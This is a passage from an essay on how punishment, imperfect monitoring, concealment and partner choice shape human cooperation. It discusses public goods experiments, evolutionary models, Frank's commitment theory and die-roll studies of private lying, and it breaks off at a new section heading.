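Here ξ is the chance that they recognise a refusal, and b and c are again the benefit and cost of helping. If they also inflict a loss β on those with a bad reputation, the condition becomes ξ(b + β) > c, provided that the loss of future benefits is enough to make punishers bear the cost of punishing. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 25 per cent chance of recognition, withholding help is not enough, because ξb is only 0.75. Adding a punishment of β = 3 raises the left side to 1.5, which is greater than c. But Murase keeps ξ fixed. If defectors could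 invest in better disguises, as Becker's offender does once hiding is allowed, a heavier punishment would lower ξ by giving them more reason to hide.

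## What happens when those who punish see only part of what is done?

In Becker's model, the public pays police and courts to catch and convict offenders. Members of a small group have to do the punishing themselves, bear the burden of it, and rely on whatever evidence they have. They may miss offences, as Murase's observers do, and may also punish innocent people.

### Who pays for punishment?

Economists study this problem with the public goods game. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010), each member of a group of four received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and could put any number of them into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid each member 0.4 tokens, so contributing one gained the group 0.6 tokens but cost the contributor 0.6. Players could then spend a token to take three from someone else. When they could see exactly what the others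 had given, they contributed 16.8 tokens on average. In an earlier experiment without punishment in the same laboratory, the average was 9.2.

The whole group gains when a free rider starts contributing, but only the punisher bears the burden of punishing. A selfish player would therefore leave punishing to others, which is called second-order free-riding. For a male cleaner fish, punishing a female by chasing her is worth the effort because she then behaves better towards him. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* notes that human experiments seldom find such a benefit to the punisher.

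Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, set out a standard evolutionary model of the problem. Suppose that a share x of a group cooperates and punishes, and that everyone else defects. Cooperating costs C. Punishing costs K if everyone else defects, and punishment costs a defector P if everyone else punishes. Since both types benefit equally from the public good, punishers do better than defectors when

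Px > C + K(1 − x)

With the values that Powers and colleagues used in their simulations (C = 0.1, K = 0.1 and P = 0.5), punishers take over if they make up more than a third of the group, and defectors take over if punishers make up less than that.

Cooperators who never punish avoid the payoff loss K(1 − x), so they do slightly better than punishers as long as there are any defectors. As they replace the punishers, defection can become advantageous again. In the simulations in *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game* (Hintze and Adami, 2010), selection stopped favouring punishment once defectors had almost disappeared. The tendency to punish then drifted at random, which could let defection return.

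Defectors can also punish cooperators. Powers and colleagues found that this "antisocial" punishment can prevent cooperation from evolving under a range of group structures.

### How good evidence convicts innocent people

Under imperfect monitoring, punishers see only a partial or error-prone signal of what someone did. A public signal is the same for everyone, like an announcement to the whole camp. Private signals differ between observers, as when one hunter sees Cephu leave the line and another thinks he stayed in it. Someone who punishes an apparent cheat may then look to others like a bully attacking an honest man.

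Suppose 10 people in a camp of 100 are defectors, and a public signal is right about each person 90 per cent of the time. It identifies nine of the 10 defectors but also wrongly implicates nine of the 90 cooperators, so half of the people the camp punishes are innocent. The table shows how this share changes when defectors become rarer or learn to hide, while each cooperator still has a 10 per cent chance of looking guilty.

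| Defectors in the camp | Chance that a defector looks guilty | Defectors punished | Cooperators punished | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 27 | 7 | 21% |
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 9.9 | 92% |
| 10, hiding well | 10% | 1 | 9 | 90% |

Accusations are less reliable in a camp where fewer people defect. False accusations also weaken deterrence. With a fine F, a defector expects to lose 0.9F and a cooperator 0.1F, so defecting adds only 0.8F to the expected penalty. In the last row, defecting adds nothing, so no fine can deter it.

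Private signals can help if people compare them. If the camp punishes only when two independent observers agree, it catches about eight of the ten defectors and only one innocent person. This fails if both observers are repeating the same rumour.

### Punishing despite doubt

Grechenig and his colleagues tested the effect of private errors on 192 people, mostly students. In some groups, each player received a separate report of what every other player had contributed. These reports were correct either 90 or 50 per cent of the time, and an incorrect report showed a random number. The table gives the average contribution and the share of the possible gain from cooperation that each group achieved, after subtracting what punishment cost the punisher and the punished.

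| Punishment allowed? | Accuracy of reports | Average contribution (out of 20) | Gain, rounds 1–5 | Gain, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100% | 16.8 | 42% | 69% |
| Yes | 90% | 16.4 | 48% | 44% |
| Yes | 50% | 11.3 | 12% | 8% |
| No | 100% | 9.2 | 55% | 37% |
| No | 50% | 8.8 | 54% | 34% |

When reports were accurate, it took a few rounds for the gains from punishment to cover its cost. When reports were 90 per cent accurate, people contributed almost as much, but in the later rounds they were not significantly better off than groups without punishment. When reports were 50 per cent accurate, people would have been much better off if nobody had punished.

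Players could have chosen not to punish, but unreliable evidence made them punish more often. When half the reports were wrong, they punished on 25 per cent of occasions, up from 13 per cent when all were right, although each punishment was a little milder. For each punishment point they received, players who had given less than average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 tokens, while those who had given at least the average cut theirs by about 0.5.

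People sometimes consider the quality of evidence when they decide whether to punish. Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, found that it affected how often third parties punished someone who might have taken another player's money. But an audience may make punishers less careful about evidence. In *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking*, people punished more when others could see whether they punished, and they more often punished without first looking at the evidence.

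### Does stronger punishment help?

Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, studied errors in public records over a longer period. Their 339 participants played 50 rounds in groups of three, and chose each time whether to contribute all 20 of their tokens or none. In half of the treatments, the public record wrongly listed 10 per cent of contributions as non-contributions, but always listed non-contributions correctly. Regular punishment removed three points for each point the punisher spent, and strong punishment removed six.

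| Punishment | Contribution, accurate record | Earnings, accurate record | Contribution, faulty record | Earnings, faulty record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Regular | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With a faulty record, regular punishment more than doubled contributions but left people poorer. Each extra token contributed adds half a point to average earnings, so the increase was worth about 2.8 points per person, while punishment cost about 5.8, counting both what people spent on it and what they lost to it. Strong punishment raised contributions by 12 tokens, worth six points per person, and cost about 4.6 because people used it less, so it left them better off.

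The loss from regular punishment is uncertain, because it was statistically significant in a regression but not in a simpler comparison of group averages. Strong punishment did significantly better than regular punishment, but about as well as no punishment.

Strong punishment also could not eliminate false accusations. People with a faulty record contributed about 80 per cent of the time under strong punishment, so nearly three in ten of the recorded non-contributions were actually contributions. Contributors who were punished were less likely to contribute in the next round, even when they could tell the record was wrong.

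Unpredictable penalties can do similar damage. In *The cost of noise* (2021), average earnings fell from 10.1 to 5.6 units a round when the size of each fine varied widely, although the average fine for a given amount spent on punishing stayed the same. Sousa (2010) found that punishment could not promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely and free riders often went unpunished.

### Giving people the benefit of the doubt

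Another response to poor evidence is to wait for more of it. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play a repeated game in pairs. Each player could pay a cost to give the other a larger benefit, and could punish a partner only by ceasing to cooperate. In most treatments, the computer reversed one move in eight, and players could not tell whether a partner had meant to defect.

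When the benefit was large enough to make cooperation worth sustaining, players still cooperated 63 to 77 per cent of the time immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with only 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without errors. Successful strategies in the games with errors usually did not punish a first defection, and many later gave the partner another chance. FORRT's replication database entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* records a successful replication of the study in 2016.

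Doubt made Fudenberg's players more lenient but made Grechenig's punish more often. One likely reason is that Fudenberg's players dealt with the same partner repeatedly, so they could wait to see whether a defection was a mistake, whereas Grechenig's could not identify each other from one round to the next. Fudenberg's players also risked a valuable partnership if they retaliated.

Rand and Fudenberg found that when players could see what their partners had intended, they cooperated about as much as players in games without errors. This suggests that the errors themselves did little harm.

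Leniency also gives cheats an opportunity. In the most generous version of the game, a player who cooperates loses 2 points and the partner gains 8, so two cooperators earn 6 each per round. A cheat could defect every other round without provoking a partner who retaliates only after two defections in a row. If neither made errors, the cheat would average 7 points per round and the partner 2. This is close to what Trivers called subtle cheating, since the partner still earns more than the zero both would get if they stopped cooperating.

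### Paying to hide and paying to watch

The errors in these experiments were random, and nobody could buy a false record. Rockenbach and Milinski (2011), in *To qualify as a social partner, humans hide severe punishment*, let people influence what others saw. Groups of four played a public goods game in front of an observer, who could replace one player after 15 rounds, either at random for free or by paying to choose which one. Players could pay to hide a decision from the observer, and the observer could pay to hide whom he was watching. Some versions of the game also let players punish or reward each other.

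Players paid to hide selfish decisions, and observers paid to hide that they were watching. Milinski describes this as a kind of "arms race" in the Max Planck Society's *Punishment of egoistic behaviour is not rewarded*. An observer has good reason to hide, because a selfish player who knows someone is watching can cooperate until the observer looks away.

More surprisingly, players also hid severe punishment of others, even though observers chose partners by how much they contributed and largely ignored whom they had punished. The players' fear of losing partners had some basis. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* found that people are less likely to choose a partner who has punished them. If so, punishers may pay for the punishment and also lose partners, which makes second-order free-riding more tempting.

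Friehe and Utikal (2015), in *Intentions Undercover*, tested how people respond to concealment itself. One player in each pair chose between two lotteries that would split 100 points either equally or 80–20 in that player's favour. The unequal split was more likely in one lottery than in the other. The first player could then spend 10 points to lower, from 80 to 20 per cent, the chance that the second player would learn which lottery had been chosen. The second player could respond by taking points away from the first.

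Punishers who saw only that the split was unequal took away 12.5 points on average. They took more if they knew that the player had chosen the unkind lottery, and more still if they knew that the player had tried to hide it. Hiding an unkind choice therefore reduced punishment when it succeeded and increased it when it failed. Players who had chosen the kind lottery but got an unequal split by chance lost more points when punishers did not know what they had chosen.

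### Adding errors and hiding to the evolutionary models

The models of Powers and of Hintze assume that punishers see every defection. To see how much this matters, suppose that they catch a defector with probability g and wrongly punish a cooperator with probability e. Powers's condition for punishers to do better than defectors then becomes

(g − e)Px > C + K[g(1 − x) + ex]

With the same costs as before, the share of punishers needed is:

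| Chance of catching a defector (g) | Chance of punishing a cooperator (e) | Share of punishers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 63% |
| 30% | 10% | impossible |

If punishers wrongly punish 10 per cent of cooperators and catch fewer than about a third of defectors, an individual does better by defecting, even in a group where everyone else punishes.

Suppose a defector can give up some payoff to look no guiltier than a cooperator. Both then face the same expected punishment, so in a group of punishers the defector does better if hiding lowers its payoff by less than C + Ke, which is 0.11 in this example. McNally and Jackson's deceivers spread under a similar condition, that deceiving lowers their payoff less than helping would.

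Errors also make second-order free-riding worse. In a group without defectors, accurate punishers have no one to punish, so they lose nothing. Punishers who make mistakes keep punishing innocent people at a loss to themselves, so cooperators who never punish always have a small advantage over them. But Fudenberg and colleagues point out that errors make unforgiving strategies less successful in repeated games, which strengthens the evolutionary case for cooperation.

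Punishers might solve their problem by advertising. In the model in *Making an Example* (Cimpeanu and Han, 2020), some punishers give up part of their payoff to publicise their punishments, and some defectors cooperate only with punishers who do so. These fearful defectors do better than ordinary defectors because they avoid punishment, and they still exploit cooperators who never punish (second-order free riders). Advertising therefore gives punishers an advantage over these free riders, but it also favours defectors who can tell whom they can safely exploit.

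Cimpeanu and Han model defectors who cannot hide their actions from a punisher, while the deceivers in McNally and Jackson's model can hide but are not fined. Neither model includes the contest that Rockenbach and Milinski observed, in which one side pays for concealment and the other for better evidence. A model of that contest would also need to include how mistakes harm honest people, who might pay to make their own conduct easier to see.

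## How could policing breed real virtue, and can people tell it from pretence?

Honest people have a reason to make their conduct easier to see only if others treat them better for it, and punishment alone does not ensure this. Punishment makes cheating less attractive, but someone who follows a rule out of conviction escapes punishment no more often than someone who follows it out of fear. The person with conviction also gives up whatever he could have gained by cheating unseen. Anyone who argues that policing breeds virtue has to explain what makes up for that loss.

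### A conscience that also recommends cheating

Boehm's explanation starts with self-control, which saved men who were prone to bullying from being killed or driven out. He told Smithsonian magazine that "self-control translates into conscience". People who felt shame and judged themselves by the group's rules before acting stayed out of trouble. He thinks chimpanzees and bonobos hold back only because they fear what others will do to them.

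Boehm takes his definition of conscience from Alexander, who in 1987 described it purely in terms of reproductive success. Boehm therefore accepts that conscience also prompts people to cheat a little when it benefits them.

His account explains why people restrain themselves when the group is likely to find out, but not why they would do so when it isn't. Conscience as Alexander describes it weighs the chance of discovery, so it does not amount to virtue. It could even help with concealment, since someone who can foresee the group's anger knows what to hide.

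Shame and remorse may involve less calculation than Alexander's definition suggests. A thief can feel remorse about a theft that nobody has noticed, and if the remorse is strong enough, he will stop stealing even when he would not be caught. But Boehm's evidence does not show how often this happens, and his survey of executions includes very few cheats. He thinks that reputation favoured altruism directly, because people preferred to marry and forage with generous partners. Punishment, in his view, favoured it only indirectly, by supporting the conscience and holding back the altruists' competitors. He expects altruists and free riders to continue to coexist.

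### Norms that people come to value

Norm internalisation means coming to value following a rule for its own sake. Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, simulated how a capacity for it might evolve. The people in their models decide whether to join collective work and whether to punish free riders, weighing their material payoff against the value of following the group's norm. They give the norm no weight at first, but that weight can increase over the generations.

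In simulations, internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions. It evolved much more easily when groups promoted punishing free riders than when they promoted only the work. Most simulated people ended up giving the norm moderate weight, although some simulations also produced a few who would make extreme sacrifices for the group and others who were unaffected by norms.

*Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* extends this model, and in its version policing breeds virtue mainly in the people who punish. It simulates 500 groups of 16 people, with a norm that values cooperation and punishment separately, each from 0 to 1. Cooperation evolved reliably when both values were 0.5. When the value placed on cooperation was 1.0 and punishment stayed at 0.5, only about 3 per cent of people cooperated, probably because free riders exploited anyone who internalised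 the norm. Where punishment did sustain cooperation, the population split into two types. Vigilantes had internalised the norm and punished offenders even though doing so lowered their own payoffs. The rest cared only about their payoffs and cooperated to avoid punishment.

The result also depends on competition between groups. Within a group, people who ignore the norm do better than those who follow it, so internalisation spreads only because cooperative groups replace uncooperative ones. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman, 2021) also points out that punishers in Gavrilets and Richerson's model can reach every defector, so nobody gains by hiding.

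Odouard and his colleagues changed that assumption. In their simulations, about half of all actions go unobserved, and people know how likely they are to be seen. Anyone caught defecting loses their share of the public benefit. Norm internalisers do whatever most of their group does, even when it puts them at a disadvantage.

These internalisers never became a majority, averaging between almost none and a third of the population depending on the conditions. In a cooperative group, an internaliser keeps contributing when nobody is looking, a sacrifice that others can avoid. Yet cooperation increased substantially, and it increased most when internalisers made up only about a tenth of the population. They started bursts of cooperation when there had been very little and made those bursts last longer, mostly by changing what everyone else did. They were not always more cooperative than others,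 since an internaliser in a group of defectors learns to defect.

### The danger of misjudging

Someone who cheats only when it seems safe will sometimes misjudge when it is. Dan Sperber and Nicolas Baumard argued in 2012 that people who can't be sure of being unseen are better off cooperating sincerely than calculating each time. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, simulated the closely related problem of not knowing whether one will meet a partner again.

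In Delton and colleagues' examples, helping gives the partner three times what the helper gives up. Half the pairs meet only once and the other half meet repeatedly. Each player gets an imperfect clue about which kind of pair it is in. A player who cooperates helps at the first meeting and then copies the partner's last move.

To see why mistakes matter, suppose that helping costs 1 and is worth 3, that the partner is willing to cooperate, and that repeated pairs meet ten times. In a single meeting, a cheat saves 1. In a repeated pair, two cooperators earn 2 each time, or 20 in total, whereas a cheat earns 3 at the first meeting and nothing afterwards, and so loses 17 by cheating. If p is the chance that the pair will meet again, cooperating pays when

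17p > 1 − p

This is true whenever p is more than 1/18, or about 6 per cent, so a player who is 90 per cent sure of never seeing the partner again should still help.

In one set of simulations, players formed the most accurate beliefs they could, and evolution determined how often they cooperated with partners they believed they would not meet again. At the start, they never cooperated in these cases.

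| Average length of repeated interactions | Chance that a player who expects a one-off is wrong | Cooperation despite expecting a one-off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 16% | 87% |
| 10 rounds | 16% | 96% |
| 10 rounds | 7% | 47% |

Delton and colleagues suggest the same reasoning applies to people who think nobody is watching, although they did not simulate this. *Why humans might help strangers* makes a similar argument about bystanders. If being caught not helping is worse than helping needlessly, selection might favour people who usually behave as if someone could see them.

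The last row of the table shows a limit to this argument. When better clues cut players' error rate from 16 to 7 per cent, cooperation fell by half. Selection favours sincerity here only while people are bad at telling when cheating is safe. By this logic, random inspections would encourage a general habit of obedience, while inspections on a fixed schedule would encourage people to cheat between visits.

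Whether the habit is virtue is also debatable. In a second set of simulations, players always defected once they had concluded that a meeting was a one-off, but they evolved to demand very strong evidence first. They cooperated in about 60 per cent of one-off meetings and defected in only 1 per cent of repeated ones. In a reply to critics, Delton and colleagues call a psychology that is generous without expecting to gain "anything but Machiavellian". That seems right for a player who cooperates 96 per cent of the time while believing that cheating is safe, but the players in the second set are better described as extremely cautious.

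Odouard and colleagues also object that the argument assumes a world full of people who return favours and retaliate against cheats. No single strategy of this kind is stable in the long run. Such strategies also work badly in larger groups, where people cannot stop contributing in response to one cheat without hurting everyone else.

### Not checking the price

Partner choice means choosing whom to cooperate with, and leaving those who cheat instead of punishing them. It can reward motives as well as actions if people prefer partners who would never consider cheating. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, give the example of a colleague asked to proofread a paper, who makes a better impression by agreeing at once than by first asking how many pages it has.

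Their model is called the envelope game. In each round, the first player receives a sealed envelope with the amount she could gain by cheating written inside. She decides whether to look, and then whether to cooperate. The second player sees both decisions, then continues or ends the relationship.

Suppose cooperation earns each player 1 per round, and there is a 90 per cent chance of another round as long as the second player wants to continue. Cooperating for as long as the relationship lasts is then worth 10 to the first player. If she cheated, she would earn 2 in nine rounds out of ten and 30 in the other, and the second player would lose 20.

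If the first player looks and finds 30, she will cheat, since she has only 10 to lose. The second player would do better to leave someone who does this, because staying brings a gain of 1 nine times out of ten and a loss of 20 the other time, an average loss of 1.1 per round. But if the second player leaves anyone who looks, the first player does best to cooperate without looking, since that earns her 10, while cheating without looking would earn her 4.8 on average.

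In general, not looking can sustain cooperation where looking cannot if

pL + (1 − p)H ≤ a / (1 − w) < H

L and H are the low and high gains from cheating, p is the chance that the gain is low, a is the payoff from cooperating in one round, and w is the chance of another round. The second player must also lose, on average, by staying with someone who cheats only when the gain is high. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations that learn or evolve. Under these conditions, some populations came to cooperate without looking, but others ended up with only cheats and partners who left at once.

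This model comes closest of these to virtue, because a person who never looks at the temptation cannot be swayed by it. Hoffman and colleagues also describe a version in which looking reveals how likely the relationship is to continue. They use it to suggest that people may have learned not to consider who is watching, so that others can rely on them when nobody is watching. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) applies the idea to partners who meet only once.

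The argument assumes that the second player can tell when the first has looked. If she could look in secret and cheat only when she found 30, the relationship would be worth about 20.5 to her, twice as much as honest cooperation. But in this example, secret looking stops being worthwhile if he notices about a quarter of her looks and never suspects her wrongly.

Hoffman and colleagues think that looking is hard to hide. People who deliberate take longer, their pupils widen and their hearts beat faster, and they may blush, stammer or ask revealing questions. They also cite an experiment in which people thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet without hesitating. The claim that looking is hard to hide is plausible for decisions people make on the spot, but less convincing for a decision someone can think about alone the night before.

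### Frank's commitment model

The economist Robert Frank made visible feelings central to an earlier theory. Frank (1987) uses the example of blushing in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but people are more willing to trust someone they know would blush. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that, in Frank's theory, guilt stops people from cheating even when a cool calculation favours it. Because guilt is hard to fake, others can treat signs of it as evidence of trustworthiness.

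A numerical example shows how honest people (cooperators) and cheats (defectors) can coexist. Two cooperators who work together earn 4 units each, and two defectors earn 2 each. A defector who exploits a cooperator earns 6 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. A cooperator can also give up 1 unit to scrutinise possible partners, which reveals the defectors and guarantees a cooperative partner.

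Let h be the share of cooperators in the population. A cooperator who accepts anyone earns 4h on average, and one who scrutinises partners earns 4 − 1 = 3. These payoffs are equal when h is 75 per cent. Defectors earn 2 + 4h if nobody scrutinises them, but only 2 if everybody does, because they can then pair only with each other.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator without scrutiny | Cooperator with scrutiny | Best choice for cooperators | Defector's earnings as a result |
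|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.0 | Scrutinise | 2.0 |
| 75% | 3.0 | 3.0 | Either | Between 2.0 and 5.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 3.0 | Accept anyone | 5.6 |

When cooperators make up less than 75 per cent of the population, they scrutinise their partners and earn more than defectors, so they become more common. Above 75 per cent, they stop scrutinising, and defectors earn more. The population therefore settles at about 75 per cent. If all the cooperators scrutinised partners two times out of three at that level, defectors would earn an average of 3, the same as cooperators.

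Neither type disappears, because each does well when it is rare enough. Honest people who rarely meet cheats become careless, which lets cheats exploit them. When cheats are common, honest people make the effort to find each other. According to a teaching summary from Living Economics, defectors are more numerous when detecting them costs more. With these payoffs, the share of cooperators is 90 per cent if scrutiny costs 0.4 and 60 per cent if it costs 1.6. Once it costs 2, a cooperator who scrutinises partners earns no more than a defector, and cooperation collapses.

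Refusing to deal with someone is a form of exclusion, so this is a model of policing that favours virtue. One advantage over the models of norm internalisation is that it doesn't need competing groups. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that commitment can also work without repeated meetings. It also notes that commitment can favour anger and vengefulness, so the dispositions that evolve may not all be attractive.

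The assumption that scrutiny always works is weak. Collins suspects that emotion is fairly easy to fake, and gives the example of psychopaths who appear trustworthy. If cheats are still rare, it may be because people eventually find out what they did and ruin their reputations, in which case blushes matter less than Frank thought. The economist and game theorist Ken Binmore (2006) is more dismissive, admitting to "a weary sense of déjà vu" about the theory that involuntary facial expressions reliably reveal how someone will behave.

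Hoffman and colleagues also point out that a person who is sincerely in love today might fall out of love tomorrow, just when leaving becomes attractive. This is a problem because a sincere feeling is useful to a partner only if it lasts. Their own model avoids it because the partner needs to know only whether someone is calculating now.

### How visible is sincerity?

Motives are hard to observe directly, and *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* concludes that signals of them must require some sacrifice if others are to rely on them. One way to measure how well people can judge others' motives is to ask them who is lying. In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many such experiments and found that people were right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

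After a short meeting, people can predict what someone will do somewhat better than chance. Frank tested this with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. Their participants talked to each other and then played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay also found in 2016 that predictions were better than chance.

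But beating chance may not be enough to stop selfishness from spreading. Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, agree that people who can make promises face to face predict each other's choices better than chance. They attribute this to conditional cooperation, meaning that many people cooperate if they expect the other person to. But selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators, so selfishness would spread if income determined who had more offspring. This is a real difficulty for Frank, who replied in the same journal issue (Frank 2005). By his own standard, a theory may credit people with unselfish tastes only if those tastes do not hold them back in competition for resources.

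The payoffs from Frank's model can be used to estimate how good people's judgement would have to be. Suppose that judging a partner is free but is right only with probability q, and that cooperators cooperate only with people they judge to be cooperators. Pairs form at random. The average payoffs are then:

- cooperator: 2q + 2h
- defector: 2 + 4h(1 − q)

Cooperators do at least as well as defectors if

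h ≥ (1 − q) / (2q − 1)

| Accuracy of judgement (q) | Share of cooperators needed |
|---|---|
| 54% | impossible |
| 67% | nearly 100% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 13% |

With these payoffs, people have to be right at least two-thirds of the time, even when almost everyone in the population cooperates. The requirement would be lower if cooperation produced a larger gain. The 54 per cent figure is only a rough guide, because spotting a lie is a different task from judging a partner. Still, it is far enough below 67 per cent that judging strangers at a glance probably could not have sustained honesty by itself.

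Face shape does not seem to help people tell virtue from pretence, since the ratio of a face's width to its height is a doubtful marker even of aggression. Expressions are more promising. Hoffman and colleagues cite studies in which people used a partner's expression to decide whether to cooperate. But if people rely on an expression, cheats would benefit from learning to imitate it.

### Gossip and long acquaintance

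Members of a small band could judge the same person many times. If someone's judgements are right 54 per cent of the time, the majority of 30 separate judgements would be right about two-thirds of the time, and the majority of 100 would be right about 79 per cent of the time.

These figures assume the judgements are independent, which they rarely are. A good liar may fool the same people in the same way for years. Long acquaintance probably helps more because it gives people a record of what someone did on many occasions, including some when he did not expect anyone to find out. Pepei's story about the dog, for example, worked only until someone caught him.

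People also learn through gossip what others have seen. Boehm, in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, observes that many of the offences foragers condemn can happen with no witness but the victim. The victim has to tell the others, and they have to decide whether to believe it. He therefore sees gossip as a way to detect offences as well as to pass the time.

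A good reputation can be very valuable. Boehm describes research on the Aché, a South American foraging people, which found that when the head of a household was ill or injured, others gave more help to those who had been generous, especially if their generosity had been a burden, than to those who had been well off but stingy. Helping when it is a burden is better evidence of sincerity than helping when it is easy, because a pretender would be more likely to avoid the burden.

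People can lie when they gossip, which destroyed cooperation in simulations by Számadó and colleagues. Gossip also conveys what someone did more reliably than why they did it. A person who is generous in order to be talked about will get much the same reputation as one who is generous anyway, at least until the two face a choice they think nobody will hear about.

Strict policing can make motives even harder to judge. In the camp of 100 people described at the beginning, 80 appear to keep the rule, and 40 of those are sincere. If heavier penalties made the 20 open offenders either obey from fear or hide their offences, all 100 would appear to keep the rule, and the sincere share would fall from 50 to 40 per cent. Good conduct would then be a worse guide for anyone looking for an honest partner.

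## How do people behave when nobody can see them?

When everyone keeps a rule in public, their private behaviour may show who would keep it anyway. Private cheating is hard to measure because watching people could change what they do. Economists and psychologists often get around this by using dice or coins. They know how often a fair die or coin should produce each result, so they can tell that a group has cheated without knowing which members did.

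### Private die rolls

*Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) introduced the most widely used version of this experiment. Students in Zurich rolled a die while the experimenters were out of the room, then typed in a number as the result of their first roll. Reporting a one to five paid that many Swiss francs, and reporting a six paid nothing. The students could check that the die was fair by rolling it again as often as they liked, so the experimenters could not tell from the die what the first roll had been.

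| Payoff reported (francs) | Expected if everyone is honest | First-time participants (389) | People taking part a second time (111) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 11.6% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 35.0% | 52.3% |

People who reported a payoff of zero were presumably telling the truth, since falsely reporting zero would have gained them nothing. Honest people roll each number equally often, so the 6.4 per cent who reported zero were about a sixth of all the honest people, which puts the honest share at 39 per cent. The share who claimed five francs was 18.3 percentage points higher than expected. Some people who would always claim the maximum really did roll a five, so Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi multiplied the excess by 6/5 and put this group at 22 per cent at most.

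The estimate of how many people are honest is fragile because it multiplies the small number who reported zero by six. Of the 111 people who took part twice, 13 reported zero the first time and five the second, so the estimate falls from 70 per cent to 27 per cent. Chance may explain part of that drop, but these people clearly lied more the second time, when 77 per cent claimed four or five francs, up from 52 per cent.

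More people also claimed four francs than chance would produce, so some of them lied but passed up the extra franc they could have claimed. They may have thought a four would look more honest. When 41 newcomers guessed what others had reported, 61 per cent did not expect this excess of fours. Some people may just have wanted to avoid seeming greedy. In a version without a die, 34 students chose a payment between zero and five francs. Four of them took four francs, but 85 per cent took five, so modesty is probably not the main reason so few people claimed five when there was a die.

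Giving up a franc to avoid suspicion is a form of concealment, similar to Trivers's subtle cheating. This behavior is odd here because nobody could have punished a liar.

### How much do people lie?

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of this type, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. It scored the results from 0, the average for an honest group, to 1, where everyone claims the maximum. The average was 0.23, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In the Zurich experiment, an honest group would average 2.5 francs, and a group at the international average would claim about 3.1. The first-time participants claimed about 3.5, so they were less honest than average.

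A group could score 0.23 if 23 per cent of its members lied for the full gain, or if nearly half lied and took half of it. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies*, therefore also estimated the share of people who lied, using 565 experiments. In die-roll tasks, at most 52 per cent lied, and the group took 30 per cent of the available gain. In matrix tasks, where people search for pairs of numbers that add up to ten and then mark their own work, 48 per cent lied but the group took only 17 per cent. A perfect score would have looked suspicious, because in 91 per cent of these experiments nobody solved every puzzle. In coin-flip tasks, where a small lie is impossible, only about 30 per cent lied.

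These figures are approximate. Gerlach and colleagues found signs of publication bias in almost all their measures, and about 77 per cent of the experiments used students. After they adjusted for other differences, the share of liars was 15 percentage points lower in field experiments than in laboratory experiments. *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) criticises the whole field. One of the field's best-known findings, that people cheat less after a moral reminder such as recalling the Ten Commandments, failed a large replication. People who received the reminder claimed to have solved slightly more puzzles than those who did not.

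### When someone could recognise the lie

In one version of the Zurich experiment, students took their winnings from an envelope of coins and dropped the rest, sealed, into a box by the door, so the experimenters could not find out what any individual had claimed. This anonymity made no significant difference to how much people took.

Abeler and colleagues instead moved the random draw onto a computer, so they could see afterwards whether each report was true. Participants stayed anonymous, so a liar had no reason to fear losing a place in later experiments. People overstated their results significantly less than when nobody could see the draw. Comparing the two experiments suggests that people mind others being able to tell that a claim is false more than they mind others knowing what they claimed.

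In another test, participants drew from an urn, and Abeler and colleagues varied the chance of drawing the result that paid more. When they raised it from 10 to 60 per cent, the share of people who lied to get the higher payment rose by almost 30 percentage points. The reward for lying was the same, but claiming the higher payment was less suspicious because more people were doing so honestly. Only two of the models they considered fitted all their results, and in both, people want to be honest and to look honest.

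Participants in a die-roll game might still worry about a hidden camera. Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy (2017) removed that possibility with a "mind game", in which people thought of a number, which no camera could record, then saw a die roll and said whether the two matched. People lied more than in the ordinary die-roll game. They also lied more when the payment was larger, whereas payment size had made little difference when they reported an actual roll. Some of the honesty in die-roll experiments may therefore come from fear of exposure.

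Gerlach and colleagues also found fewer liars in experiments that could trace individual behaviour. This comparison is harder to interpret, because in three-quarters of the matrix tasks, experimenters misled people into thinking that nobody was tracking their performance. Tracking could have deterred those people from lying only if they suspected it.

### Tossing a coin to look fair

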